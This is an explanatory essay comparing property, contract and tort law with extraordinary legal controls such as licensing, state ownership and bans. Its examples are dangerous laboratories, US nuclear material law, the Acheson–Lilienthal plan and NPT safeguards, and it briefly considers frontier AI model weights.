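# Special Legal Controls on Catastrophic Technologies, Compared with Property, Contract and Tort Law

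## What property, contract and tort law do, and what makes a control extraordinary

Private law (property, contract and tort) governs most dangerous activities, and private parties enforce it mainly through lawsuits. People own quarries, reservoirs and chemical plants, buy and sell what those sites produce, and sue when they are harmed. For nuclear material and dangerous pathogens, governments have restricted or replaced these arrangements with state ownership, licences, secrecy, bans and special rules on compensation. Lawmakers and scholars now debate whether the most capable AI systems need similar controls.

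Property law gives an owner rights over a thing that bind everyone else, so nobody may enter the land or take the machine without consent. Contract law makes promises binding between the people who exchanged them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a tort as a wrongful act by one person that injures another or costs them property. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that a tort claim, unlike a contract claim, does not need a legal relationship between the parties. Each American state and each member of the European Union has its own tort law.

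In property, contract and tort law, the person with the grievance enforces the law by suing. An owner sues a trespasser, a buyer sues a seller who failed to deliver, and a neighbour sues a factory for the harm it causes. The state supplies the judge and makes the loser pay, but no official decides whether to bring the case, and the courts act only if someone sues.

If a filter fails at a laboratory beside a town and a dangerous pathogen escapes, the townspeople can recover their losses under a negligence rule only if the laboratory failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping an inspection. Under strict liability, the laboratory pays even if it took reasonable care, though a victim's own carelessness may still reduce or defeat the claim.

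Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives two reasons why strict liability tends to reduce accidents more than negligence does. First, it encourages precautions that courts cannot easily judge. Under negligence, a construction firm may keep an ageing crane because a victim would struggle to prove that the firm clearly needed a new one. If the firm must pay for every crane accident, it has a reason to replace the crane. Second, strict liability gives even a careful firm a financial reason to do less of an activity that stays dangerous despite the care, whereas under negligence a careful firm pays nothing. Negligence gives potential victims more reason to be careful, but Shavell thinks this usually matters less. That seems right for the laboratory, since the town can do little about a failed filter.

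A court can respond to a proven wrong with damages (money for the loss) or an injunction (an order to stop or not to start). The choice can decide whether a business survives. In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970), seven neighbours complained of dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant near Albany, New York. The trial court put their permanent losses at $185,000. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant and employed over 300 people there. Until then, New York courts had granted an injunction whenever a nuisance (a wrongful interference with someone's use of land) did substantial damage, even if closure would cost far more than the harm. A majority of the Court of Appeals of New York instead ordered an injunction that would lapse once the company paid permanent damages.

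Judge Jasen, dissenting, called this the licensing of a continuing wrong. He thought the company would lose its incentive to clean up once it had paid, and he would have given it 18 months to stop the nuisance or face the injunction. The majority expected the risk of such payments to spur research into cleaner methods. Both may be right. The prospect of damages can lead a company that has not yet paid to pollute less, but a company that has already paid permanent damages to its neighbours saves nothing in damages by doing so. The majority also declined to set pollution policy through a single lawsuit. It thought the problem needed technical research, public money and regional controls, which were the government's responsibility.

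A court awards damages after the harm. It can grant an injunction earlier, but only if somebody sues and persuades a judge. Public regulation often applies earlier still. Where prior approval is required, an official must permit the laboratory's work before it starts, and working without a permit is an offence even if nobody falls ill. This also shifts the burden of proof from the townspeople, who in court must show that the laboratory wronged them, to the laboratory, which must usually show the licensing authority that its precautions are good enough.

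### Three ways to protect an entitlement

Calabresi and Melamed (1972) fitted these remedies into a single framework in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. When two people's interests conflict, the state must first decide who prevails, and the winner has what Calabresi and Melamed call an entitlement. The state must then decide how to protect it. Suppose the town is entitled to be free of the laboratory's risks.

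Under a *property rule*, the laboratory may open only if the town agrees, at a price the town accepts. No court decides what the town's safety is worth.

Under a *liability rule*, the laboratory may open without residents' consent, but it must pay for the harm it does, and a court sets the amount. The court's amount applies even to a resident who would have demanded ten times as much.

Under an *inalienability rule*, no one may sell the right to run the laboratory. A sale would be void even if every resident agreed to it and the laboratory offered a high price.

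The entitlement could also start with the laboratory, so that the town would have to buy it out at a price the laboratory accepts. Calabresi and Melamed identified another rule, which writers on nuisance had overlooked, that lets the town close the laboratory if it pays compensation set by an outsider. Courts seldom impose this rule, but legislatures can do something similar when they close something down and pay the owner.

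If each of the ten thousand residents had a veto, any one of them could block the laboratory by refusing to sign. Bargaining can fail even when a deal would benefit everyone, as Calabresi and Melamed show with the example of a park. A thousand people each own a plot that they value at $8,000, and 100,000 citizens of a neighbouring town would each pay $100 for a park on the site. The land is worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the citizens, so a sale would leave everyone better off. It may still fail because some owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, or because some citizens say the park is worth nothing to them and hope that the others will pay. A government can avoid both problems by setting the price itself, but it may pay an owner less than the plot is worth to him. Bargaining is even harder for accidents, because a driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone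 he might hit.

The case for banning a sale rests largely on harm to people outside the bargain. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours suffer, and there are usually too many of them to organise and pay him not to sell. The state could tax the sale by the amount of the expected damage, but Calabresi and Melamed argue that where no buyer would pay such a tax, a ban gets the same result without the expense of calculating it. They add that some harms have no acceptable measure in money. They mainly meant moral offence, but in discussing pollution they also mention later generations who might inherit damage they cannot reverse. Both arguments apply to the laboratory. An outbreak would spread beyond the town, so residents who sold their consent would be selling other people's safety as well as their own.

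Calabresi and Melamed see criminal penalties as the added deterrent that keeps property rules from becoming liability rules. If a thief owed only the market value of what he took, anyone could take anything and pay for it later. A permit requirement needs similar penalties, because otherwise the fine becomes a fee for working without a permit.

In practice, all three rules can apply to the same property. A private buyer can acquire a house only with the owner's consent, the government can take it by compulsory purchase at an official price, and the owner cannot sell it while drunk. Scholars have disputed the economics of these rules since 1972. According to *Optional Law in Property*, many later articles reject the claim that property rules work better where bargaining is easy, while several property scholars reply that the counterexamples in those articles do not come from property law.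 Catastrophic risks differ because bargaining with everyone at risk is close to impossible, so the dispute matters less here.

### Private law's own rule for unusual hazards

Judges had a response to exceptional danger well before nuclear technology existed. The best-known case is *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided by the House of Lords in 1868. Two mill owners had a reservoir built near a coal mine, above old shafts loosely filled with soil and rubbish. The mill owners did not know about the shafts, but their engineer and contractor had noticed them and had not taken proper care. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through and flooded Fletcher's mine.

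Fletcher won without having to show that the mill owners were at fault. The Lords adopted Mr Justice Blackburn's rule that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns limited this to a "non-natural use" of the land. Lord Cranworth added that the owner was liable however careful he had been. An owner could still avoid liability if the victim caused the accident, or perhaps if an act of God did.

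The judges were probably thinking of disasters much larger than a flooded mine. In the House of Lords case *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), Lord Bingham recalled that reservoirs had burst with catastrophic results in 1852 and 1864, the second time while Fletcher's case was under way. In *Transco*, water leaking from a pipe in a block of 66 council flats washed away the embankment under a gas main. The gas company sued for its repair costs and lost. Lord Bingham kept the old rule but confined it to exceptionally dangerous things that an occupier keeps in extraordinary circumstances and that escape onto someone else's land. In his view, the rule protects only interests in land and gives no claim for death or personal injury.

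That last limit is severe in a case like the laboratory's. Its operator would be strictly liable for contaminating a neighbour's fields, but a neighbour who caught the disease would have to prove negligence or find a statute that helped him. Lord Bingham also observed that few if any English claimants in the previous sixty years had won on *Rylands* alone. The High Court of Australia absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994, and a Scottish judge called the idea that it applied in Scotland "a heresy which ought to be extirpated".

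American courts developed a broader version, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which does cover injury to people. The current test is in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Blasting is the standard example. The laboratory would surely count as uncommon. A court might find it harder to decide whether the risk is highly significant, because containment is meant to make the remaining risk small.

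Shavell objects to the requirement that an activity be uncommon before strict liability applies. American courts have at times treated operating dams, transporting hazardous substances and spraying pesticides as common, and so applied negligence instead, however dangerous these activities are. Shavell argues that the advisers who drafted the first *Restatement* in 1938 invented the requirement, and he says that no other country restricts strict liability in this way. That last claim seems inconsistent with *Transco*, where Lord Bingham asked whether the use of land was quite out of the ordinary for its time and place.

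Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but someone must still be hurt, and that person or their heirs must identify the source of the harm and sue. The defendant must also be able to pay, and economists' doubts about relying on lawsuits for very large losses start there. Lord Bingham agreed with an earlier judge that Parliament is generally better placed than the courts to impose strict liability for high-risk operations, because a statute can name the activities it covers and set precise terms.

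### Extraordinary controls

An extraordinary control is a legal rule that removes an activity from ordinary ownership, bargaining or litigation because of the scale of harm the activity could cause. Strict liability does not go that far, because a strictly liable laboratory still owns its samples and can deal with whom it likes, open without permission and publish its results, and its victims can still sue for ordinary damages. An extraordinary control takes away at least one of these freedoms or rights. The controls are listed below, roughly from mildest to harshest.

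| Control | Applied to the laboratory | What it displaces |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The operator must report what it stores and any accident | Only the choice to keep silent |
| Special liability rules | Victims may claim only from the operator, perhaps only up to a cap | The right to recover ordinary damages |
| Restricted dealing | Suppliers may sell samples only to buyers who pass a check | Freedom to contract |
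| Prior approval | Nobody may begin work without a permit | Freedom to act without permission |
| Secrecy | Scientists may not publish certain findings | Freedom to publish |
| State ownership | The government owns the samples and decides who may hold them | Freedom to own |
| Ban | Nobody may run the laboratory at any price | Freedom to own, contract and act |

A disclosure duty is not extraordinary by itself, since companies report many things to authorities and can still own, trade and be sued as before. The table includes it because control begins there and because regulators can hardly enforce the harsher measures without knowing who holds what.

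Prior approval is difficult to classify because drivers need licences too, and driving is still generally seen as within private law. Almost anyone who passes a test can drive, people buy and sell cars freely, and injured pedestrians can sue. A permit becomes extraordinary when officials may refuse it to competent and willing people because a single failure could hurt a great many others. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the state then holds the veto that a property rule would have given to the town, so the laboratory cannot buy it from the residents.

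Special liability rules also differ somewhat from other special controls, because a cap on damages burdens the victims, not the operator. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) describes liability in the nuclear power industry as strict, exclusive and limited, meaning that victims need not prove fault but can claim from only one party, and total damages are capped. Whether this arrangement benefits victims depends on how high the cap is and how much they could have collected without it.

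### Frontier AI and model weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, such as producing text, images or audio. A model's weights are the learned numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network. Training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's performance, and together they largely determine its output for any given input. The finished weights are a computer file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and a thief can copy the file without removing the owner's version. A model that counts as frontier AI this year may no longer count next year, even though its weights and capabilities remain the same.

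## Why lawsuits and bargaining fall short for catastrophic losses

Economists who compare bargaining, lawsuits and regulation usually ask whether each leads people to take the precautions that are worth their cost. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is a loss multiplied by its probability. If a laboratory can remove a 1 in 100 chance of a $200,000 loss by fitting a $1,000 filter, the filter is cost-justified because it prevents $2,000 of expected harm.

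### Bargaining with millions of strangers

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argued that the people involved will reach an efficient result by themselves if bargaining costs nothing. One of its examples is the English case of *Sturges v Bridgman*. A confectioner had used two mortars in his business, one for more than 60 years. A doctor moved in next door and, eight years later, built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. The noise and vibration from the mortars kept the doctor from listening to his patients' chests, and a court ordered the confectioner to stop using them.

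Coase pointed out that the order need not have silenced the mortars. Suppose the mortars earned the confectioner £300 a year and cost the doctor £200. The doctor would give up his injunction for anything above £200, and the confectioner would pay up to £300, so the mortars would keep running. If the confectioner had won the case, the doctor would have offered at most £200 to stop them, and the confectioner would have refused. The mortars would run either way, and the ruling would determine only whether the confectioner had to pay the doctor.

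The Coase theorem, as Medema (2020) states it, holds that if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, resources end up in an efficient use whoever holds the rights at the start. For the outcome to be the same whoever starts with the rights, other conditions must also hold, including that people's wealth does not limit how strongly they can express what they value. That condition fails badly for risks to life. If a dangerous laboratory has the right to operate, the townspeople can offer it no more than they own to stop, but if they have the right to stop it, they can ask any sum for their consent. Who holds the right would therefore matter even if bargaining cost nothing.

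Bargaining takes time and money, as Coase stressed. A party must find out whom to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the others keep to it. The confectioner had to bargain with only one neighbour, but a laboratory whose pathogen could start a pandemic would have to bargain with everyone the disease might reach. Even at $10 each, agreements with 50 million people would cost $500 million, before any spending on safety. People not yet born cannot sign a contract. A government could bargain for them, but it would then be deciding which risks they bear, which is close to regulation.

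Coase accepted much of this. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, he thought government regulation was particularly likely to help in cases such as smoke that affects a vast number of people, because handling them through markets or firms might be expensive.

Tort law, however, does not require a prior bargain. If courts always made injurers pay the full loss, a firm would treat a stranger's injury as its own expense and take every cost-justified precaution. Licences or bans are therefore justified only if both bargaining and lawsuits fail.

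### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

A firm usually knows its equipment, staff and costs better than an official who visits twice a year, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. This is an argument for liability over regulation, but it is weaker for accidents that almost never happen. A laboratory that has never had an escape has learned little about escapes, and an authority that collects reports of near misses from hundreds of laboratories may know more.

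One reason to prefer regulation is that those who cause harm may never be sued. Victims may not know who harmed them, or an illness may appear years after the firm responsible has closed. If a pathogen escaped from a laboratory and spread across several countries, most victims would struggle to prove which laboratory had released it. After an extreme catastrophe, there might be no working court to hear their claims.

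*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes that tort law handles very low-probability events more effectively than regulation, which seems right for a toy that injures one child in ten million but wrong for a rare event with an enormous loss. Liability tends to cost less to run when accidents are rare, because courts spend little until someone brings a claim, while inspectors draw salaries every year. But if the expected loss is $1 billion a year, an inspectorate that costs $20 million a year pays for itself by preventing 2% of that loss.

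Shavell thought existing law follows these considerations fairly well. Lawsuits mainly control ordinary accidents, while regulators directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment. For catastrophic risks the considerations conflict, because the firm may know the most about the danger and still be unable to pay for the harm.

### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens its incentives. Let x be the firm's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if an accident happens. Society does best with the lowest total of spending on care and expected loss:

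x + p(x)L

A firm with assets A can never pay more than A. Under strict liability, if it cares only about its expected costs, it chooses the x that minimises

x + p(x) min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the firm's assets at least equal the loss, the two expressions are the same and the firm takes the right amount of care.

A firm whose assets, A, are smaller than the loss it could cause, L, spends too little on care, because it can lose no more than A. Let p(x) be the probability of an accident when the firm spends x dollars on care, so that −p′(x) is the fall in probability from one more dollar. Society gains from more spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which happens when −p′(x)L = 1. The firm stops when −p′(x)A = 1. Each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before, so the firm stops at a lower x. A firm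 with very few assets spends nothing on care.

(Shavell's own version treats care as effort, so that it does not use up money the victims could claim. Treating it as money changes little when a firm spends a tiny fraction of its assets on care.)

A hypothetical accident that would cause a $1 trillion loss and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A precaution that halves that chance would save society $500 million a year in expected losses, so it is worth buying if it costs $200 million a year.

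But a firm with $100 billion in assets would expect to pay $100 million a year in damages without the precaution and $50 million with it. It would have to spend $200 million to save $50 million, so it would not take the precaution. It would do so only if it had at least $400 billion in assets.

| Firm's assets | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Firm's yearly saving | Does it spend $200 million? |
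|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million | No |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| $400 billion | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million | Yes |

The prospect of damages gives the $100 billion firm only a tenth of the incentive it should have, although its managers may also dread killing people, which the model leaves out. A rich company can also leave itself little to lose by putting the hazardous work into a subsidiary with hardly any capital, or by borrowing from secured lenders, who are repaid before accident victims.

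The firm will also do too much of the activity. With the precaution in place, the activity costs society $700 million a year, including $200 million for the precaution and $500 million in remaining expected losses. It should go ahead only if it is worth more than that. But the firm skips the precaution and expects to pay $100 million, so it goes ahead whenever it expects to earn more than $100 million. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of only $100 million. Because the utility cannot lose more than it owns, it may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

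A negligence rule gives the firm a somewhat stronger incentive to take care. If courts treat the precaution as part of reasonable care, buying it saves the $100 billion firm its entire expected liability of $100 million. The firm still declines, but the level of assets at which buying the precaution breaks even falls from $400 billion to $200 billion. Shavell shows that, in general, firms begin to take efficient care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. But negligence still doesn't encourage precautions that courts cannot judge, and it gives a careful firm no reason to do less of the activity.

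The chance of escaping suit further weakens the firm's incentive to take precautions. If victims could trace the accident to the firm only half the time, its expected damages would halve again, and under strict liability it would buy the precaution only if it had at least $800 billion in assets.

### What compulsory insurance changes

Firms have little reason to solve this problem by buying insurance voluntarily. Shavell describes an injurer with $30,000 who might cause a loss of $100,000. Seven-tenths of his premium for full cover would go towards the $70,000 he would never have paid. For the $100 billion firm, the share is nine-tenths. An injurer who dislikes risk might still buy cover if he had enough to protect, but one who cares only about expected costs would buy none.

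Suppose a legislature requires the firm to insure against the full $1 trillion, and the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the precaution. A fair premium is $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. The firm saves $500 million by spending $200 million, so it buys the precaution. It also carries on the activity only if it expects to earn more than $700 million a year, the combined cost of the premium and the precaution, which is the right test for society.

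If an insurer cannot observe how much care a firm takes, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does. In Shavell's model, a fully insured firm then takes no care, which is worse than leaving it uninsured with $100 billion to lose. Shavell expects insurers to be better at checking equipment, which they can inspect cheaply, than conduct, such as how well a utility trains its operators. An insurer could confirm that a laboratory has a working filter, but it would be much harder to know whether tired technicians follow the rules.

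Compulsory insurance is also limited by insurers' capital. An insurer with $50 billion that promises to pay $1 trillion is itself judgment-proof. A smaller policy helps only up to its limit. If the $100 billion firm had to carry $10 billion of cover, and the premium reflected its care, the precaution would save it $55 million a year but cost $200 million. The firm would need $300 billion of cover for the precaution to break even. Insurers can pool their capital, as they do for nuclear plants, but a pool has a limit too. Insurers would also have to estimate the probability of an accident that may never have happened before.

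The legislature could instead require firms to own enough to pay for the losses they might cause. In the illustrative case the minimum would be $400 billion, which few companies could meet. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that such requirements may shut out firms that ought to take part. His earlier article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A firm willing to pay $100,000 for the risk should arguably be free to run the plant even if it does not own $2 million. But such a firm does not actually pay for its expected losses unless someone charges it before the accident.

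Courts can sometimes collect damages from a parent company or shareholders when the firm itself cannot pay. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no assets to lose, although Shavell notes that imprisonment is costly for society. Some scholars would use punitive damages in smaller cases to make up for uninsurable risks.

### Taxes and limits on quantity

A tax on risk would charge the firm every year, before any accident. In the illustrative case, the tax would be $1 billion a year without the precaution and $500 million with it. The firm would behave as if it had full insurance from an insurer that monitored its precautions. The government could also control the activity directly, by ordering particular precautions or by limiting how much of the activity firms may do, including banning it entirely.

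In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman worked out when a limit of this kind is better than a price. If the government knew everything, the choice would not matter, because it could set a price that produced any quantity it wanted. The choice matters when the government is unsure about firms' costs. Setting a price then leaves the quantity uncertain, because firms adjust until the cost of one more unit equals that price, while setting the quantity leaves the cost uncertain.

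Weitzman counts output as something good, such as clean air or, here, safety. Let σ² be the variance of the government's error about marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). Let C″ be the rate at which marginal cost rises, and B″ the rate at which marginal benefit changes. B″ is negative because each extra unit of safety helps less than the one before. The advantage of prices over quantities is then approximately

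Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

Quantities are better when Δ is negative, which happens when marginal benefit falls more steeply than marginal cost rises. Uncertainty about the benefits does not appear in the formula because it causes the same loss under both methods, unless benefits and costs tend to move together.

Weitzman illustrates this with an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the government offered a price per flight, the cheapest operators would come forward, but it couldn't be sure how many flights it would get. Too few would mean disaster, and extra ones would be useless. If the government ordered the flights instead, it would waste some money but get the right number.

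Nuclear material has a similar threshold, since a bomb needs a minimum amount of it. If a tax per kilogram were slightly too low, a buyer might gather enough for a weapon. An enforced limit would prevent that even if officials misjudged how much the buyer would pay. A tax works better where each extra unit of a hazard adds about the same harm, because firms that can reduce the hazard cheaply will do most of the reducing. Weitzman found that this advantage grows with the number of independent producers.

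He still suspected that prices could be "a disastrous choice of instrument" far more often than quantities. His formula assumes that the government's uncertainty about marginal cost is fairly small, which may not be true of a new and dangerous technology. The formula is therefore more a reason to be cautious about prices than a way to calculate when to use them.

*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* objects that Weitzman's argument holds only if the government must charge a fixed tax rate. A tax whose rate rose steeply near the threshold could deter the buyer of nuclear material before he reached it. In principle, damages work in much the same way, because a court awards the actual loss, however fast it grows. But a firm's payments stop growing once they reach the value of its assets, so damages provide no extra deterrence against the greatest harms.

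A rising tax avoids that flaw only if officials can measure what they are taxing. In Weitzman's example of open-pit mines, nobody can easily measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can easily check whether a mine has adopted a particular anti-pollution technology. Catastrophic risk is usually even harder to measure. An inspector can test a laboratory's filter, for example, but cannot measure the probability of an epidemic.

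### What regulators may get wrong, and why liability still helps

Direct regulation works only if officials know which precautions to require. If they overlook the $200 million precaution, or order a useless one at the same price, the public gains nothing. Coase warned in *The Problem of Social Cost* that officials are fallible, face political pressure and have no competitors to keep them in check. He added that they enforce general rules even in cases that the rules plainly do not fit. He believed economists overestimated the benefits of regulation, though he admitted that this did not show where regulation should stop.

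An industry may also capture its regulator, meaning that officials come to serve the firms they oversee instead of the public. This seems especially likely with new technologies, because a few firms may employ most of the experts on whom officials rely. Capture can also affect taxes. Weitzman thought that an agency with the power to set prices might be more likely to give in to special interests than a legislature that sets quantities.

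Even well-chosen safety rules leave firms with too much reason to engage in hazardous activities. A firm that obeys the rules does not pay for the expected losses that remain, so it may run a plant whose costs to society exceed its benefits.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally advantageous. In the illustrative case, for example, suppose a regulator orders the $200 million precaution, which cuts the yearly probability to 1 in 2,000. The firm's engineers know of another change, unknown to the regulator, that would halve the risk again for $10 million a year. Under regulation alone, the firm has no financial reason to make the change. If the $100 billion firm also faces strict liability, the change saves it $25 million a year in expected damages,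 so it makes the change, and society's expected losses fall by $250 million a year.

Regulation can also correct a weakness in negligence law. Firms cannot be sure what a court will later regard as reasonable care, so some will take too little and hope for a lenient judge. A regulatory minimum prevents this. Because the fear of a lawsuit still pushes firms above the minimum, officials can set it lower than they would without liability, so a badly chosen standard does less harm. They have less room to lower it for catastrophic losses, because strict liability gives a firm with $1 billion in assets only a thousandth of the proper incentive to prevent a $1 trillion loss. The minimum then has to provide nearly all of the incentive.

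Regulation and liability also stop complementing each other if a firm that obeys the regulator no longer has to pay damages. This defence would reduce the risk of litigation and might encourage useful work that firms would otherwise avoid. But it would also leave the firm with no financial reason to make the $10 million change that only its engineers know about.

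## State ownership and licensing of nuclear material

A government that does not trust lawsuits or inspectors to control a dangerous material can own the material itself. The United States did this with nuclear material in 1946. Congress let private companies run reactors from 1954 and own nuclear fuel from 1964, but required a licence for both.

### Government title, 1946 to 1964

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a new federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Previous owners received compensation. The Commission could supply material to a university or hospital, though never enough for a bomb, and had to recall it from anyone who broke the safety rules.

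Congress also made the Commission the sole owner of any plant that could produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Private companies could run these plants under contract, but they had to accept frequent inspections and needed permission to subcontract. Uranium ore could stay in private hands, although a miner needed a licence to sell more than a trivial amount. The controls were therefore stricter for material that was closer to being usable in a weapon. Illegal possession of fissionable material was punishable by up to five years in prison, or by death if the offender meant to injure the United States.

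These rules prevented private nuclear power because an ordinary reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium. A large power station therefore produces plutonium in quantity, and only the Commission could own a facility that did so. Even for other civilian uses, the Commission had to report to Congress on the likely social, economic and international effects, then wait 90 days before issuing a licence.

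Patents caused the most bitter fight, which Newman and Miller, in *Patents and Atomic Energy*, describe as a direct conflict between national security and private property. Congress abolished patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and compensated their holders. Inventors in these fields had to report their discoveries to the Commission within 60 days.

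The owner of a patent on a peaceful use of atomic energy could keep it, but the Commission could declare the patent "affected with the public interest". Any company licensed for atomic work could then use the invention in that work for a reasonable royalty, which the Commission would set if the two sides could not agree. No court could order the company to stop. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, Congress replaced a property rule with a liability rule, because the patent owner could no longer refuse the use and was entitled only to payment.

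The US Congress treated other property similarly. The Commission decided how much to pay for what it took. An owner who thought the sum too low received half of it at once and could sue for the rest. Owners could still use private law to claim money, but not to get the material back.

Congress admitted in the 1946 Act that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and it expected to revise the law. It did so in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which declared that atomic energy had peaceful as well as military uses and allowed private companies to own and run reactors under licence. But according to the US Code, the government kept title to the fuel, now called special nuclear material, whether a licensed reactor used it or produced it. A power company leased its fuel and, under *42 USC 2073*, could also be charged for what the reactor consumed.

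The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (US Congress, 1964) ended this arrangement. A clause still in the US Code extinguished any title the government held solely because of the 1954 rule. Writing as a Commission official, Johnson (1966) described the change in *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* as the end of mandatory government ownership. The government could still choose to own material, as it does for weapons. Private ownership of power-reactor fuel became mandatory in mid-1973.

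The 1964 Act let companies buy and sell nuclear fuel. The US Congress also extended the existing provision on mortgages and other liens over reactors to cover fuel, which made it easier for companies to borrow. The change mattered a good deal to accountants and lenders, but a buyer still needed a licence to possess fuel, including plutonium, and Congress stated that nothing in the Act reduced the Commission's power to regulate it.

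### Why inspection alone looked hopeless

It isn't obvious why the government originally needed to own nuclear fuel if a licence and regular inspections can control it in private hands. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a March 1946 plan for controlling atomic energy worldwide, gives the fullest answer. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, led the committee responsible for the plan, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, later the Atomic Energy Commission's first chairman, did most of the work.

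The board began by looking for an inspection system that would provide security, but concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that no such system could work as the main safeguard while nations ran their own atomic industries. Even if countries agreed to use their reactors only for power, the reactors would still make plutonium, and an inspector would have to judge what each owner intended to do with it. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

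*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and thorium, or control it through leases, and run every mine, refinery, enrichment plant and large plutonium-producing reactor. It would be illegal for a nation to carry out these activities itself, whatever its purpose. If a nation opened its own uranium mine, the mine itself would be what the report calls a "red light", and nobody would need to wait for evidence of a bomb.

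Suppose the world has 200 uranium mines and one of them secretly diverts 2% of its ore. If nations own the mines, inspectors must audit all 200 accurately enough to notice that loss. If only an international authority may mine uranium, its inspectors need only look for mines it does not run. The same reasoning supports many licensing systems, because inspectors can check whether a laboratory has a permit much more easily than they can discover what its scientists intend.

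The board also doubted that a pure police force could keep up with the technology. It thought that good scientists would not join an agency that only inspected, and that inspectors who built nothing would soon fail to recognise new dangers. The authority would therefore do its own research, even on atomic explosives. Acheson's committee agreed in its letter in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) that an agency with merely police-like powers offered little hope of security.

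Under the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, nations and companies could still run research reactors, make medical isotopes and eventually generate power. An international authority would approve the reactor designs, visit the sites and lease out only "denatured" fuel, which the report's board of consultants thought unsuitable for bombs. The board was too optimistic about plutonium, because weapon designers can use even the impure plutonium from an ordinary power reactor.

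The argument depends on facts about atomic energy in 1946. Rich uranium deposits seemed rare, and a bomb programme needed so many large and unusual installations that the board thought nobody could hide the whole effort. State ownership makes violations easier to spot only if outsiders can see the forbidden activity. The board also left hard political questions unanswered, including how to compensate countries for their uranium and how to place the plants so that no country gained an advantage by seizing those on its soil.

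The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations in 1946. The Soviet Union made a rival proposal, and the talks reached an impasse.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's different course

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, left atomic industries under national control and relied on the kind of inspection that the board had rejected. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency, on all their peaceful nuclear material. A country declares its material, keeps records and reports changes. Inspectors count and measure it, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to accept safeguards, though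 all five have agreed to some.

The Agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" early enough for other governments to respond. For plutonium it sets this at 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might need. At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% would amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The board had foreseen this difficulty with lawful plants. Inspectors therefore have to rely on cameras, seals and frequent checks as well as the accounts.

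Iraq exposed a different weakness by running a secret enrichment programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. They learned the programme's extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the Agency introduced an optional additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The long dispute over Iran's enrichment plants has largely been about their purpose, a question the board had hoped to make irrelevant.

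Still, under a system that left the material with its owners, nuclear weapons have spread much less than the board predicted. Only nine countries have them, and three of those (India, Israel and Pakistan) never joined the treaty. Safeguards do not fully explain this, because American and Soviet security guarantees, the cost of a weapons programme and the threat of sanctions also discouraged governments from building them.

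### Ownership on paper in Europe

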